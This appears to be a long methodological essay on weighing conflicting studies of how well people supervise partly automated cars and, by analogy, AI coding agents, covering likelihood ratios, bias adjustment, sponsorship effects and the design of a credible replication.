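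Errors are harder to see in software than on the road. A driver who looks up will usually see a stopped lorry, even if he wrongly expects the car to brake, but a silent defect looks like working code. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded eye movements and heart rate, and neither reliably distinguished the people who caught a defect from those who missed it. Time spent was a better indicator, at 10.8 minutes for defects that people fixed and 5.8 minutes for those they missed, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. Many people use an agent so that they can do something else meanwhile, so looking away isn't a lapse in this work. Glance measures and counts of secondary tasks therefore have little value here.

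Software has a great advantage for researchers because the work can remain available to check afterwards. They can draw a random sample of approved commands or accepted code, have experts search it for errors, and count those the supervisors missed. As with MIT's disengagements, records of interruptions, refusals or repairs cannot replace that count. None of the field studies above took such a sample.

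Agents also change faster than cars. The longest one in a thousand turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans, so its figures on manual approval describe a setup that many users no longer have.

Anthropic, like Tesla, holds the most detailed records and decides what to publish. Its privacy rules also prevent its own researchers from reading the sessions behind its February figures, which depend on a model's classifications. But outsiders can study the supervision of software agents more easily than the supervision of cars, because GitHub's records are public and an experiment with 80 volunteers at their computers doesn't require a test track.

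The time course of vigilance on a motorway probably doesn't apply to supervising software agents. Mackworth's volunteers watched without a break, whereas half the turns in Claude Code last less than about 45 seconds, and people come and go during the long ones. If attention to agents declines, the number of uneventful approvals since the last visible error may predict the decline better than minutes spent watching. The results from Anthropic's testers and from the six people in Dissanayake's experiment both suggest this, but neither study was designed to test it.

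## How to weigh studies that conflict

Counting the studies on each side would not settle how well people supervise partly automated cars. Some address different questions, some would probably have produced the same result whatever the drivers did, and several come from the same few research groups. The steps below deal with these problems in order, using the driving studies as the example.

### Match the target quantities

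The first step is to write down what each study measured, in whom, and compared with what.

| Study | Outcome | People | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* | Late or missed responses at disengagements | Tesla owners | Nothing |
| Morando and colleagues | Glances off the road | Tesla owners | The period after a disengagement |
| Reagan and colleagues | Secondary tasks and hands off the wheel | People lent a Volvo for a month | Manual driving by choice |
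| Lohani and colleagues | Heart rate and spare attention | Beginners on 20-minute drives | The same people driving by hand |
| Greenlee and colleagues | Hazards detected over 40 minutes | People in a simulator | People steering in the simulator |
| Tesla | Major collisions per mile | Tesla drivers | Teslas driven by hand |

Several of these conflicts are only apparent. The beginners in the Utah experiment were about as alert when supervising as when driving by hand, while the heaviest users in the Volvo trial spent a third of their time on secondary tasks. These findings can both be true, because a driver's heart rate can stay normal during a secondary task such as eating, and people who behave well on their first day may not do so after a month. The Utah drivers tended to disagree that automation let them do more things unrelated to driving, but they had no phone and a researcher sat beside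 them. The 2019 paper and the glance studies are also compatible, because they measured different outcomes.

Matching studies more closely can also bring a conflict back. If experience explains why the Utah and Volvo results differ, the Utah drivers should have relaxed once they knew the cars. Reagan and colleagues describe a follow-up that tested the Utah drivers again on the same routes after six weeks with the cars. Their mental workload was now higher with automation than when they drove by hand, although on the simpler interstate it had fallen since the first test. Reagan and colleagues note that this does not fit well with their own finding, because people who take on more secondary tasks presumably have attention to spare. Experience alone doesn't explain the difference, but the setting might, since the Utah tests took place on set routes and the Volvo drivers were on their own trips.

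The most important conflict, over whether supervising drivers miss more hazards than people who steer, also remains unresolved. Data on glances and phone use provide only indirect evidence. Reagan and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Schwarz and others in which people using partial automation took up other tasks and then did not recover from an unexpected failure, although the researchers had told them to watch for one. This suggests that distraction leads to missed hazards, but it does not show how many more a distracted supervisor misses than a distracted person who is steering.

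Only two rows of the table come close to answering the question directly. Greenlee and colleagues found a steeper decline among supervisors than among people who steered. Lohani and colleagues found no significant difference in responses to the buzzer, whereas Biondi and colleagues, who also used a detection task on real roads, found a steeper decline under automation. Differences in what the studies measured aren't enough to reconcile these results, so a reader has to judge how much weight to give each one.

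### Ask how probable each result was

A result is strong evidence for a hypothesis only if it would have been much less likely under the rival hypothesis. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. It updates a belief by simple multiplication:

odds after the study = odds before the study × likelihood ratio

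Odds of 1 to 1 correspond to a probability of 50%, and odds of 3 to 1 to 75%. The Bayes factors in the Utah paper are likelihood ratios of this kind, averaged over the range of effects that each model allows.

On ordinary roads, people may miss about as many hazards when supervising as when steering, or they may miss many more. Suppose a study designed like MIT's would report no failures 95% of the time if people supervise well and 85% of the time if they supervise badly. The second figure is high because a hazard that the driver misses usually passes without a disengagement. The likelihood ratio is 95/85, or about 1.1. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely before reading the paper should now give good supervision a probability of 53%.

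These percentages are illustrative, so it is worth checking what happens when they change.

| Chance of no failures if drivers supervise well | Chance if they supervise badly | Likelihood ratio | Belief in good supervision, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 53% |
| 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 90% |

The strength of the evidence depends on the second column, which depends in turn on how often Autopilot switched itself off in a tricky situation. Inattentive drivers are most likely to fail at those moments. As a rough model, suppose they respond late 5% of the time when this happens, and that coders would see no other failures. If the sample contains three of these events, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.95³, or 86%. If it contains 45, the chance is only 10%, and seeing no failures is strong evidence that drivers supervise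 well. The true ratio would be somewhat lower, because the events come from a small number of drivers.

Because Rei's breakdown does not count these events separately, readers cannot tell which row of the table applies. Thousands more voluntary takeovers would lower the zero-failures bound but barely change the likelihood ratio.

Suppose an experiment randomly assigns people to steer or supervise in a simulator, stages the same hazards for both groups, and finds that the supervisors miss more. Assume this result has an 80% chance if supervisors also miss more on real roads. If there is no difference on real roads, the result could still occur by luck, say 2.5% of the time, or because the simulator puts supervisors at a disadvantage, such as by making them keep the automation on when they would rather drive. Call the probability of such an artefact *a*, and assume that an artefact also gives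 the result an 80% chance. The chance of the result when there is no difference on real roads is then *a* × 80% + (1 − *a*) × 2.5%.

| Probability of an artefact | Chance of the result with no difference on real roads | Likelihood ratio | Belief that supervisors miss more, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 32 | 97% |
| 10% | 10% | 7.8 | 89% |
| 30% | 26% | 3.1 | 76% |
| 60% | 49% | 1.6 | 62% |

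This randomised experiment would be extremely convincing if the simulator were a perfect copy of the road. Given realistic doubts about the simulator, it is only moderately convincing, but still more informative than the disengagement study under the original assumptions.

The two ratios point in opposite directions, so we combine them by dividing one by the other. With a 30% chance of an artefact and the original MIT figures, the result is 3.1/1.1, or about 2.8 to 1 that supervisors miss more, a probability of 74%. If the chance of an artefact is 60%, the probability falls to 59%. If instead the MIT study had only a 50% chance of reporting no failures from bad supervisors, it falls to 62%. Making both changes lowers it to 46%, so the conclusion holds under either change alone but not under both.

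The bottom row of the MIT table would be enough to reverse the conclusion. MIT could therefore change which side the evidence favors by also publishing the number of tricky situations in which Autopilot switched itself off.

### Shift and widen the estimates

A likelihood ratio suits a yes-or-no question. To estimate the size of an effect, a reader can correct each study's estimate for its likely bias and then combine the corrected estimates. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) describe a practical way to do this in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*. They developed the method to assess whether to offer all pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood an injection that stops them from forming antibodies against the baby's blood.

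One method starts by defining the target question, then describes an idealised version of each study in a short protocol, without flaws in its execution. Internal biases are differences between the real study and the idealised one, such as coders knowing whether the automation was on. External biases are differences between the idealised study and the target question, such as testing students when the question is about car owners.

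Several assessors then judge each bias separately. They ask what effect the study might have shown through that bias alone, even if the treatment did nothing. Each assessor marks a range that seems twice as likely to contain the answer as to miss it. The middle of the range shifts the study's estimate, and its width adds to the uncertainty:

adjusted estimate = reported estimate − expected bias

adjusted variance = sampling variance + variance of the bias

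Turner and colleagues treat some biases differently because those biases can enlarge or shrink a real effect but cannot create one. For example, a driving study that left out heavy users of automation might understate how much automation distracts drivers. If automation did not distract drivers at all, leaving those people out would not change the result.

In the Rhesus example, pooling eight studies in the usual way gave an odds ratio of 0.28, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.46. An odds ratio below 1 means that fewer women who had the injection formed antibodies. After all the adjustments, the odds ratio was 0.25, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.56. The variance almost tripled, but the evidence still favored the injection. The largest study lost the most influence because its uncertainty from chance was small compared with the uncertainty added for bias.

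In an invented driving example, a field trial finds that people spend 10 percentage points more of their time on secondary tasks when automation is on. The standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is 3 points. A smaller experiment that randomly chooses which days people may use automation finds a difference of 3 points, with a standard error of 5. Assessors think the field trial overstates the effect because its drivers turn automation on when the road is easy. They estimate the overstatement at about 4 points but are very unsure of its size.

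| Percentage points | Field trial | Randomised days | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported effect | 10 | 3 | 8.1 |
| Standard error | 3 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Expected bias | 4 | 0 | |
| Standard deviation of the bias | 5 | 2 | |
| Adjusted effect | 6 | 3 | 4.4 |
| Adjusted standard error | 5.8 | 5.4 | 4.0 |

Pooling weights each study by one over the square of its standard error. Before adjustment, the field trial has 74% of the weight, and the pooled interval runs from 3 to 13 points. After adjustment, it has 46%, and the interval runs from −3 to 12 points. With ten times as many drivers, the field trial's standard error would fall from 3 points to under 1 before adjustment, but only from 5.8 to 5.1 after it. A very large biased study can therefore deserve less weight than a small, careful one.

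The method's obvious weakness is that it depends on judgement. The four assessors in the Rhesus example, who were the paper's own authors, disagreed about individual biases, but the pooled odds ratio was between 0.25 and 0.31 whichever assessor's judgements they used. People committed to opposite sides of the driving dispute might disagree more, and should then publish separate results. In *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis*, Rhodes, Turner and colleagues set out to combine such opinions with measurements of how large biases have been in past trials. Road research has no comparable collection of past studies.

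Medical reviewers more often use tools that produce a grade instead of a corrected number. Reviewers using ROBINS-I, a tool for non-randomised studies, describe the ideal randomised trial that a study approximates, then rate the risk of bias from several sources, including confounding, missing data and the measurement of outcomes. The Volvo trial would probably do badly on confounding because drivers chose when to use the system. The 2019 MIT paper would be hard to rate at all because it has no manual group, and so no obvious trial that it approximates.

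GRADE, another widely used system, rates all the evidence on one question from "high" to "very low" certainty. Randomised experiments start at "high", and reviewers mark them down for problems such as imprecision or indirectness. For example, a simulator experiment with students is indirect evidence about car owners.

These grades are quick to assign and make reviewers look for the same problems in every study. But a grade of "low" does not show which way the estimate is likely to be wrong. Turner and colleagues similarly object to weighting studies by a quality score, because a score does not reflect the direction of bias and many of its items may have nothing to do with bias.

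### Count the independent sources

Three of the studies in the Rhesus appraisal compared treated women with the same group of untreated women. Turner and colleagues kept one and dropped the other two, because including all three would have counted the untreated women three times. The driving studies are connected in similar ways, but less obviously.

The reassuring 2019 paper, the Tesla glance studies, the Volvo trials and the study of Tesla's reminders all involve MIT's Advanced Vehicle Technology programme. The programme's consortium supported the work behind the Volvo paper's data, according to the paper. Pnina Gershon, Bruce Mehler and Bryan Reimer co-wrote both the Volvo paper and the Tesla glance papers.

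The overlap in drivers is smaller. The Volvo trials used different people from the Tesla studies. InsideEVs reports that the glance model drew on about 500,000 miles of Autopilot driving, whereas the 2019 paper had about 112,500. So less than a quarter of the later driving can have appeared in the earlier paper. These studies mainly share equipment, methods, funders and staff.

When studies share cameras or coding methods, there is more reason to doubt their agreements than their disagreements. If two MIT studies both find that drivers look away more, a quirk of the cameras or the coding might explain both results. Such a quirk would less easily explain why the programme's takeover counts are reassuring while its glance counts are worrying.

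The Utah group also produced several of the results. It found lower arousal in a Tesla in 2018 and no difference in the larger experiment. Two of its members, Amy McDonnell and David Strayer, also co-wrote Biondi and colleagues' 2023 paper on declining vigilance. Like the larger Utah experiment, the one in that paper used four production cars, including a Tesla Model 3. Before counting the 2023 paper as new evidence, a reader should check whether it analysed some of the same drives. If it did, the conflict would be between two methods of analysis, and someone could resolve it by running both on the same data.

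The simulator example shows how much a shared weakness can reduce the combined evidence from several studies. Suppose three experiments each find that supervisors miss more hazards, each with a likelihood ratio of 3.1. If their possible artefacts are unrelated, the ratios multiply to about 30. If all three use the same simulator and task, an artefact in one affects all three, and the combined ratio is only 3.3. Repeating the experiment could never raise it above 1/0.3.

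Greenlee and colleagues' fog experiments are close to the second case, because the same researchers used nearly the same task each time. An experiment with pedestrians in a simulated town adds more than another fog experiment would. Turner and colleagues warn that biases are probably correlated across studies in their field too. They did not adjust for this, and say they should have given the studies even less weight.

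A simple check is to set aside one body of work and see which claims still have support. Without the MIT programme, the Mercedes study still supports the claim that drivers take longer glances away under automation. Without the simulator studies, the claim that supervisors miss more than people who steer would rest mainly on the Utah group's buzzer studies, including the 2023 paper. The finding about glances therefore has broader support than the finding about missed hazards, though the finding about missed hazards matters more.

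### Allow for who paid

Much of the driving evidence comes from organisations with something to gain or lose. Medicine has the best research on how much this matters. Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which appeared in 2017, reports these ratios:

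| Outcome | Industry-sponsored compared with other studies | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 times as often | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 |
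| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 times as often | 1.05 to 1.50 |

Industry-sponsored studies did no worse than others on the standard checks for bias, and did better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who got which treatment). Cochrane concluded that these checks miss whatever makes sponsored results more favourable.

These ratios could partly reflect what companies choose to test, since a company may pay for trials of its most promising drugs or test them against weak competitors. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) rules out this explanation by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. When Wyeth alone paid for trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, Effexor did better in 12 of 14. In trials with other funding, it did better in one of three. Across all the drugs, a drug looked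 49% more effective when its manufacturer was a sponsor.

The sponsored trials were similar to the others in dose, length and patients. Oostrom found that most of the gap arose because sponsored trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug did well. The gap was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, although other practices were changing at the same time.

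A common objection to discounting interested sources is that arguments and data should be judged on their merits. This is right for arguments. Anyone can check the claim that missed hazards rarely cause a disengagement, and it would be equally sound if a rival carmaker made it. In The Drive, Niedermeyer mixes criticism of the MIT team's method with criticism of its motives. He complains that the team's stated interest in making automation "safe and enjoyable" undermines its objectivity. But neutral researchers using the same design would also have found no failures, so the complaint about motive adds little to the one about method.

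Readers see only the data that someone chose to publish. Suppose a company could report any of ten safety measures, and each has a 60% chance of looking good if its system is safe and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the company names one measure in advance, a good result on it has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the company instead looks at all ten and publishes one that looks good, it will almost certainly find one if the system is safe, but it also has an 89% chance of finding one if the system is unsafe, assuming the measures are independent. The ratio falls to 1.1 even though the published figure is accurate, so a reader can't detect the problem by examining that figure alone.

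Cutting every sponsored result by a fixed amount would be a mistake, though, because sponsored studies don't always report larger effects. In animal research on statins, which lower cholesterol, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found smaller effects in the industry studies, even though those studies more often drew conclusions that favoured the drug (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28). Discounting the industry data would have widened the gap between the two groups, so readers would have done well to ignore the conclusions and look at the data.

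A high rate of favourable results is also hard to interpret on its own. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. Doctors may cite a trial more often because its treatment worked, which would raise both figures even if no one had distorted the results.

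None of these percentages can be applied to cars. Drug trials are mostly randomised and face rules about registration, whereas a carmaker can decide what to count after seeing the numbers, so the bias could be larger. But Tesla's figures for each class of road leave less room for hidden choices than a single headline figure does. And a result that makes its producer look bad, like the long glances in the Mercedes study, if anything deserves more trust because of who published it.

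A sensible approach is to correct the visible problems first and then add an allowance for problems that outsiders can't see. Correcting Tesla's figures for road type and then dismissing them because Tesla has an interest would count the same problem against the company twice. Reviewers should also write down the reasons for their concern. With Cochrane's *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, they answer questions about the interests of funders and researchers, consider how good their information about those interests is, and then judge whether there is "notable concern".

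Researchers also build careers on theories, and journalists on exposing companies. As with a carmaker, it is useful to ask what they could have left out without anyone noticing.

### Don't count the theory twice

Vigilance research gives good reason to expect that people supervising a partly automated car will miss more hazards than people who steer, so a reader might reasonably be 80% confident of this before seeing any tests of drivers. But this confidence can also tempt the reader to accept any study that agrees.

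Group B's distraction in the second half of the Volvo trial, a figure based on 36 minutes of driving, is a good example. A reader may find it believable because it fits the theory that people grow complacent, but that theory has already contributed to the starting belief of 80%. If the study by itself has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, belief should rise from 80% to 83%. Treating the study as strong evidence because the theory makes it plausible would count the theory twice.

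A long list of small studies that agree can look like much stronger evidence than it is, because the studies may share a flaw. Five independent studies with a ratio of 1.2 would raise the same reader's belief to 91%. But if all five compared automated driving on easy roads with manual driving on harder ones, the right figure may stay close to 83%.

One safeguard is to imagine the opposite result. If distraction had fallen in those 36 minutes, most people who worry about automation would have said the sample was far too small. They should say the same about the actual result. People who trust Autopilot can ask whether they would have accepted the 2019 paper's subjective coding if it had found hundreds of late responses. Turner and colleagues recommend a similar safeguard, in which assessors judge how relevant a study's design is without knowing its results, although experts in a small field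 will often know them already.

The starting belief needs scrutiny too, because Cabrall et al. found a mismatch between classic vigilance tasks and driving experiments that limits how far the classic findings apply to cars. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* predicted a decline because supervising a car resembles a traditional vigilance task, and then tested this with a task that had the traditional features. Patricia DeLucia told Rice Magazine that the follow-up suggests the difficulty of monitoring over time "extends to monitoring an automated car". It does extend to that simulated car, but the theory was supposed to help answer whether it extends to a motorway where drivers can take the wheel when they get bored.

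A result also gives little support to a theory that could have explained the opposite result. Researchers have attributed declining detection to both underload and overload, and a flexible account of vigilance could fit the inconsistent false-alarm results in Greenlee and colleagues' experiments. A better test would be to predict before a study, for example, that detection will decline more steeply on empty roads than on busy ones.

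Theory still deserves some weight against personal experience. A driver who misses a hazard usually doesn't know it, so people who supervise well and people who supervise badly would often describe their supervision the same way. When the Tesla glance study appeared, InsideEVs commented that experienced Autopilot users would probably say they pay more attention with the system on. Many of them may well pay more attention, but their testimony has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence about missed hazards. It is useful evidence about stress and comfort.

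Reasonable people can start from different beliefs and still disagree after seeing the same evidence. With the combined ratio of 2.8 from the earlier example, someone who starts out 20% confident that supervisors miss more should end up 41% confident, and someone who starts at 80% should end up at 92%. If they then disagree about a regulation, the cause is their different starting beliefs, so arguing further about the MIT coders would not bring them together.

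### What each kind of evidence is good for

No design in the table below can answer every question, so the second column matters as much as the third. Someone who wants to know how drivers use a system in daily life should prefer a field trial to a simulator, even though the simulator gives better evidence on missed hazards.

| Kind of evidence | Best use | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded disengagements | Learning when and why drivers take over | Hazards that nobody noticed leave no record |
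| Video of glances and secondary tasks | Measuring everyday habits | Drivers choose when to use the system, and looking is not the same as noticing |
| Field trials with borrowed cars | Following changes over weeks | Few drivers, and software updates during the trial |
| Simulator and test-track experiments | Counting missed hazards and testing causes | Artificial tasks and unrealistic rates of hazards |
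| On-road tests of arousal and spare attention | Ruling out large changes in alertness | Normal arousal doesn't guarantee that drivers respond to hazards |
| Manufacturers' crash rates | Detecting large differences over many miles | Choice of what to count and publish, and confounding by road type |
| Insurance claims and independent crash studies | Estimating the effect on a car's overall safety | Most driving takes place with the system off |
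| Crash investigations | Finding out how a particular failure happened | No record of similar trips that ended safely |
| Usage records from AI agents | Describing how people approve and interrupt | Approvals don't show which errors people missed |
| Errors planted in an agent's work | Measuring the share of errors people catch | Errors are far more common than in real work |

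## What a credible replication would need

A direct replication repeats a study's procedure with new people, and can show that the original result was a fluke or a mistake. A conceptual replication tests the same claim with a different procedure, and can show that the result depended on the first team's methods.

The 2019 MIT result needs a conceptual replication. Suppose another team put cameras in 30 more Teslas, annotated only the disengagements and had coders discuss each event until they agreed, as in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*. The team would probably find almost no late responses, whether or not its drivers were attentive, because a hazard that nobody notices usually passes without a disengagement. An exact repeat could test whether other coders judge the events the same way or whether the result holds for newer software, but it could not measure how often drivers miss hazards.

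In the Volvo trials, Reagan and colleagues repeated their analysis with two new groups of drivers, but the software, training and recruitment also changed, so nobody can say why the groups differed. To persuade both sides, a study would have to identify hazards without relying on the driver's response, and change only one thing at a time.

### Finding hazards on the road video

One set of coders would watch only the road-facing video and mark every hazard, such as a stopped vehicle, debris or a car cutting in. They would not see the driver or be told whether the automation was on, because a coder who has just watched someone texting may judge an ordinary situation to be dangerous. Even with the display covered, coders may recognise the automation from how the car holds its lane, so they should also guess whether it was on, and the researchers should publish how often the guesses were right.

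A replication should define hazards by events on the road, such as a stopped lorry in the lane, rather than by how close the car came to them. Reagan and colleagues cite field research in which drivers kept longer gaps with adaptive cruise control than without it. If "hazard" meant getting too close to the car ahead, automation would remove some hazards from the count, and drives with and without it would no longer be comparable.

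Other coders would then use the face camera and the car's data to check the driver's response. A hazard would count as missed if, two seconds after it came into view, the driver had neither looked towards it nor started to brake or steer. A driver who watches the lorry and lets the car slow down has not missed it. Response time has to be measured from when the hazard appears in the road video to the driver's first action, not to when the automation disengages. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation disengaged, although usually only a fraction of a second before.

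This measure would still miss drivers who look straight at the lorry while thinking about something else. To catch this, each participant would finish with half an hour on a closed track, where an obstacle appears without warning and the car does not brake. Half the participants, chosen at random, would steer and the other half would supervise the car. Volvo's test with the rubbish bag was much the same but had no group that steered. About 80 people in each group would again be enough to detect a doubling of the collision rate from 20% to 40%.

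Agreement between coders needs careful measurement because misses are rare. If two coders each marked 2% of hazards as missed, entirely at random, they would still agree on 96% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 97% observed agreement, kappa would be only 0.23, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The coders should record their judgments separately before discussing them, so that readers can see the disagreements. Some of the coders should come from outside the research team. Wang and Zhou had their own team relabel a sample of clips and did not record who reviewed what.

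Small coding errors can also make a difference in miss rates much harder to detect. Suppose drivers really miss 1% of hazards when steering and 2% when supervising. If coders overlook a tenth of the misses and wrongly mark 1% of the noticed hazards as missed, the measured rates will be about 1.9% and 2.8%. The study would then need almost twice as many hazards to detect the difference.

MIT could test this coding on its existing recordings, but those drivers chose when to use Autopilot, so the comparison with manual driving would not be fair.

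### Random weeks with and without automation

For a fair comparison, the researchers would make automation available in some weeks and not in others, choosing the weeks at random for each driver. In the weeks without it, they would also disable adaptive cruise control, because it seems to lengthen glances by itself. Emergency braking would stay on throughout.

The main comparison would measure the effect of having automation available, so it would include all driving in weeks with and without it, even when drivers could have used the system but chose to steer. Comparing only automated stretches with manual ones would repeat the main weakness of the video studies.

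Commuters mostly drive the same roads every week, so the researchers could match the roads by counting only stretches that a driver used at similar times of day both in weeks with automation and in weeks without it. But this would leave out motorway driving by people who may take the motorway only when they have automation, so the researchers should also publish the result for all roads.

Whole weeks allow more time for habits to change than the single control days in the Utah study with borrowed cars, and the analysis could leave out the first day or two of each week. A small extra group that never had automation would help show whether manual driving changes over the months for other reasons.

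Researchers can easily withhold automation in a borrowed car, but this is harder in one the participant owns. A carmaker could disable the system remotely. Without its help, the researchers would have to ask owners not to use the system and check the car's data to see whether they complied.

### Ordinary owners over several months

The Drive objected that MIT had recruited Tesla enthusiasts. The Volvo sample was also narrow, since all 29 drivers had some college education and 17 had done graduate coursework. A better replication would invite a random sample of owners from registration or insurance records, pay them well and publish the share who refuse.

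Many of the drivers invited would refuse to take part. A commenter on Rei's summary of the MIT study asked how researchers could correct for volunteers being comfortable with being watched. They probably can't do so completely, but if an insurer supplied the claims histories of everyone invited, they could at least check whether the people who accepted had been safer drivers than those who refused.

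The study should last about six months. Most of the Volvo drivers had never used adaptive cruise control, and four weeks is a short time to form habits. People may also drive more carefully while the cameras are new, so the researchers could decide beforehand to leave out the first two weeks. They could then compare the early months with the later ones.

A replication should include some people who regularly drive for an hour or more without stopping, because a vigilance decrement takes time to appear. In the Volvo trials, the average trip yielded only 13 minutes of usable motorway driving. The replication should also record how long each driver had been on the road when a hazard appeared.

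The researchers also need to log the software version on every trip and get a list of changes from the carmaker. When Volvo's software changed during the trials, the dealership's paperwork confirmed the update but gave little detail, and a researcher discovered some of the changes on a test drive. Assigning weeks at random makes updates less of a problem, because each driver would have weeks of both kinds before and after most updates.

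### How many hazards and how many drivers

If automation had no effect, ten independent tests at the usual 5% level would still have a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. The researchers should therefore register one primary outcome in advance: the share of hazards missed in weeks with automation available, minus the share missed in weeks without it. All other outcomes, including those from the track test, would be secondary.

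The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of hazards needed in each condition:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of hazards missed, and 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To distinguish 1% from 2%, n is 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 hazards per condition.

That assumes the hazards are independent. With 50 hazards per driver and a within-driver correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. The requirement rises to about 8,000 hazards in each condition, which means 160 drivers per condition and 320 in total.

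If each driver serves in both conditions, some of the differences between careful and careless people cancel out. The design effect becomes:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ − m × η

As before, m is the number of hazards per driver in each condition and ρ is the within-driver correlation. The new term, η, is the correlation between hazards that the same driver meets in different conditions. The study needs 44 drivers if people who are careless when steering are equally careless when supervising, so that η equals ρ. It needs 160 if carelessness in one condition does not predict carelessness in the other, so that η is zero, and about 100 if η is halfway between.

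There is a further complication, because drivers won't use the automation all the time when they have it. Suppose they miss 2% of hazards with it on and 1% with it off. If it is on for 70% of the hazards, they will miss 1.7% in those weeks. The smaller difference is much harder to detect:

| Share of hazards met with automation on | Missed in weeks with automation available | Independent hazards needed per condition | Total drivers, separate groups | Total drivers, each serving in both |
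|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0% | 2,300 | 320 | 100 |
| 70% | 1.7% | 4,300 | 590 | 190 |
| 35% | 1.35% | 14,900 | 2,050 | 650 |

The last column uses the halfway value of η. In the Utah study with borrowed cars, drivers used automation more than 70% of the time on interstates, while the MIT drivers used it for about 35% of their miles on all roads. The main analysis should therefore cover only motorways. The study should recruit about 200 drivers to allow for a few dropouts.

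This is a manageable amount of driving. The MIT drivers met a tricky situation about every 13 miles on Autopilot. At that rate, 50 hazards in each of two conditions would take 1,300 miles per driver, or 13 weeks for someone who drives 100 motorway miles a week. The study would need far more drivers than MIT had, but 200 of them would have to drive at least 260,000 miles in total, which is less than the MIT cars covered.

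These numbers depend on guesses about how often people miss hazards. If drivers missed 5% of hazards when steering and 10% when supervising with the automation always on, about 430 independent hazards per condition would be enough. A pilot study with a few dozen drivers could provide better estimates of these rates before the researchers set the final size of the study.

### How many miles for crashes

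A study of crashes would have to be much larger. Suppose automation reduces crashes by 20% and both groups drive the same distance. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the study needs 7.85 × 1.8 / 0.2², or about 353, crashes in the comparison group. If that group has one crash per 500,000 miles, each group would have to drive about 177 million miles.

The current US rate is close to that. According to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), police recorded about 6.18 million crashes in 3,294 billion miles, or one per 533,000 miles. But most crashes involve more than one vehicle, and a study of individual cars would count a crash whenever one of its cars was involved. The National Safety Council, an American safety charity, reports that 10.9 million vehicles were in those crashes, so the rate for a given vehicle is one per 301,000 miles. Its estimate that includes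 unreported crashes is more than twice as high.

| What counts as a crash | Miles per crash | Miles needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes, each counted once | 533,000 | 188 million |
| Police-reported crashes, per vehicle involved | 301,000 | 106 million |
| All crashes, including unreported ones, per vehicle involved | 141,000 | 50 million |
| Tesla's "major collisions", in cars driven by hand with active safety features | 2.2 million | 780 million |

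A broad definition of a crash reduces the miles a study needs, but it groups scraped bumpers with serious crashes. Even if the study counted police-reported crashes per vehicle, 200 people driving the average American distance each year would need almost 80 years to cover enough miles.

Only an organisation with a very large fleet could do this quickly. Tesla's customers drive more than enough miles with FSD, but they choose when to use it. Tesla or another carmaker could run a proper trial by choosing at random which cars receive a new system first, then comparing all crashes in both groups until the rest receive it. Random assignment would make the two groups alike in their roads, weather and drivers. As with missed hazards, part-time use would dilute the effect. If half of all crashes happened in conditions where people used the system, it would have to prevent 40% of those to reduce the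 total by 20%.

Insurers have claims for many makes of car, but they would also need each car's mileage and a record of which cars had the system available. A regulator could require carmakers to supply both.

### Agreeing on the predictions first

Even a well-designed study may not persuade people who had no part in planning it. *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (2024), a guide for scientists, describes polarised fields in which each group says its rivals ran the wrong experiment or left out a key control. The driving dispute is partly like this. The guide's remedy is adversarial collaboration, which *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) defines as research that aims to make progress on a disagreement among the people doing it.

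The largest example so far is Cogitate, which tested two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and gives a special role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and places it mainly towards the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories designed the experiment with neutral researchers (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*). Before it began, they registered their predictions, what would count as passing or failing, and how they would interpret each result.

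Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data. They recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters, using three methods, each in at least two laboratories. They used a third of the data to refine the analysis and the rest to test the predictions.

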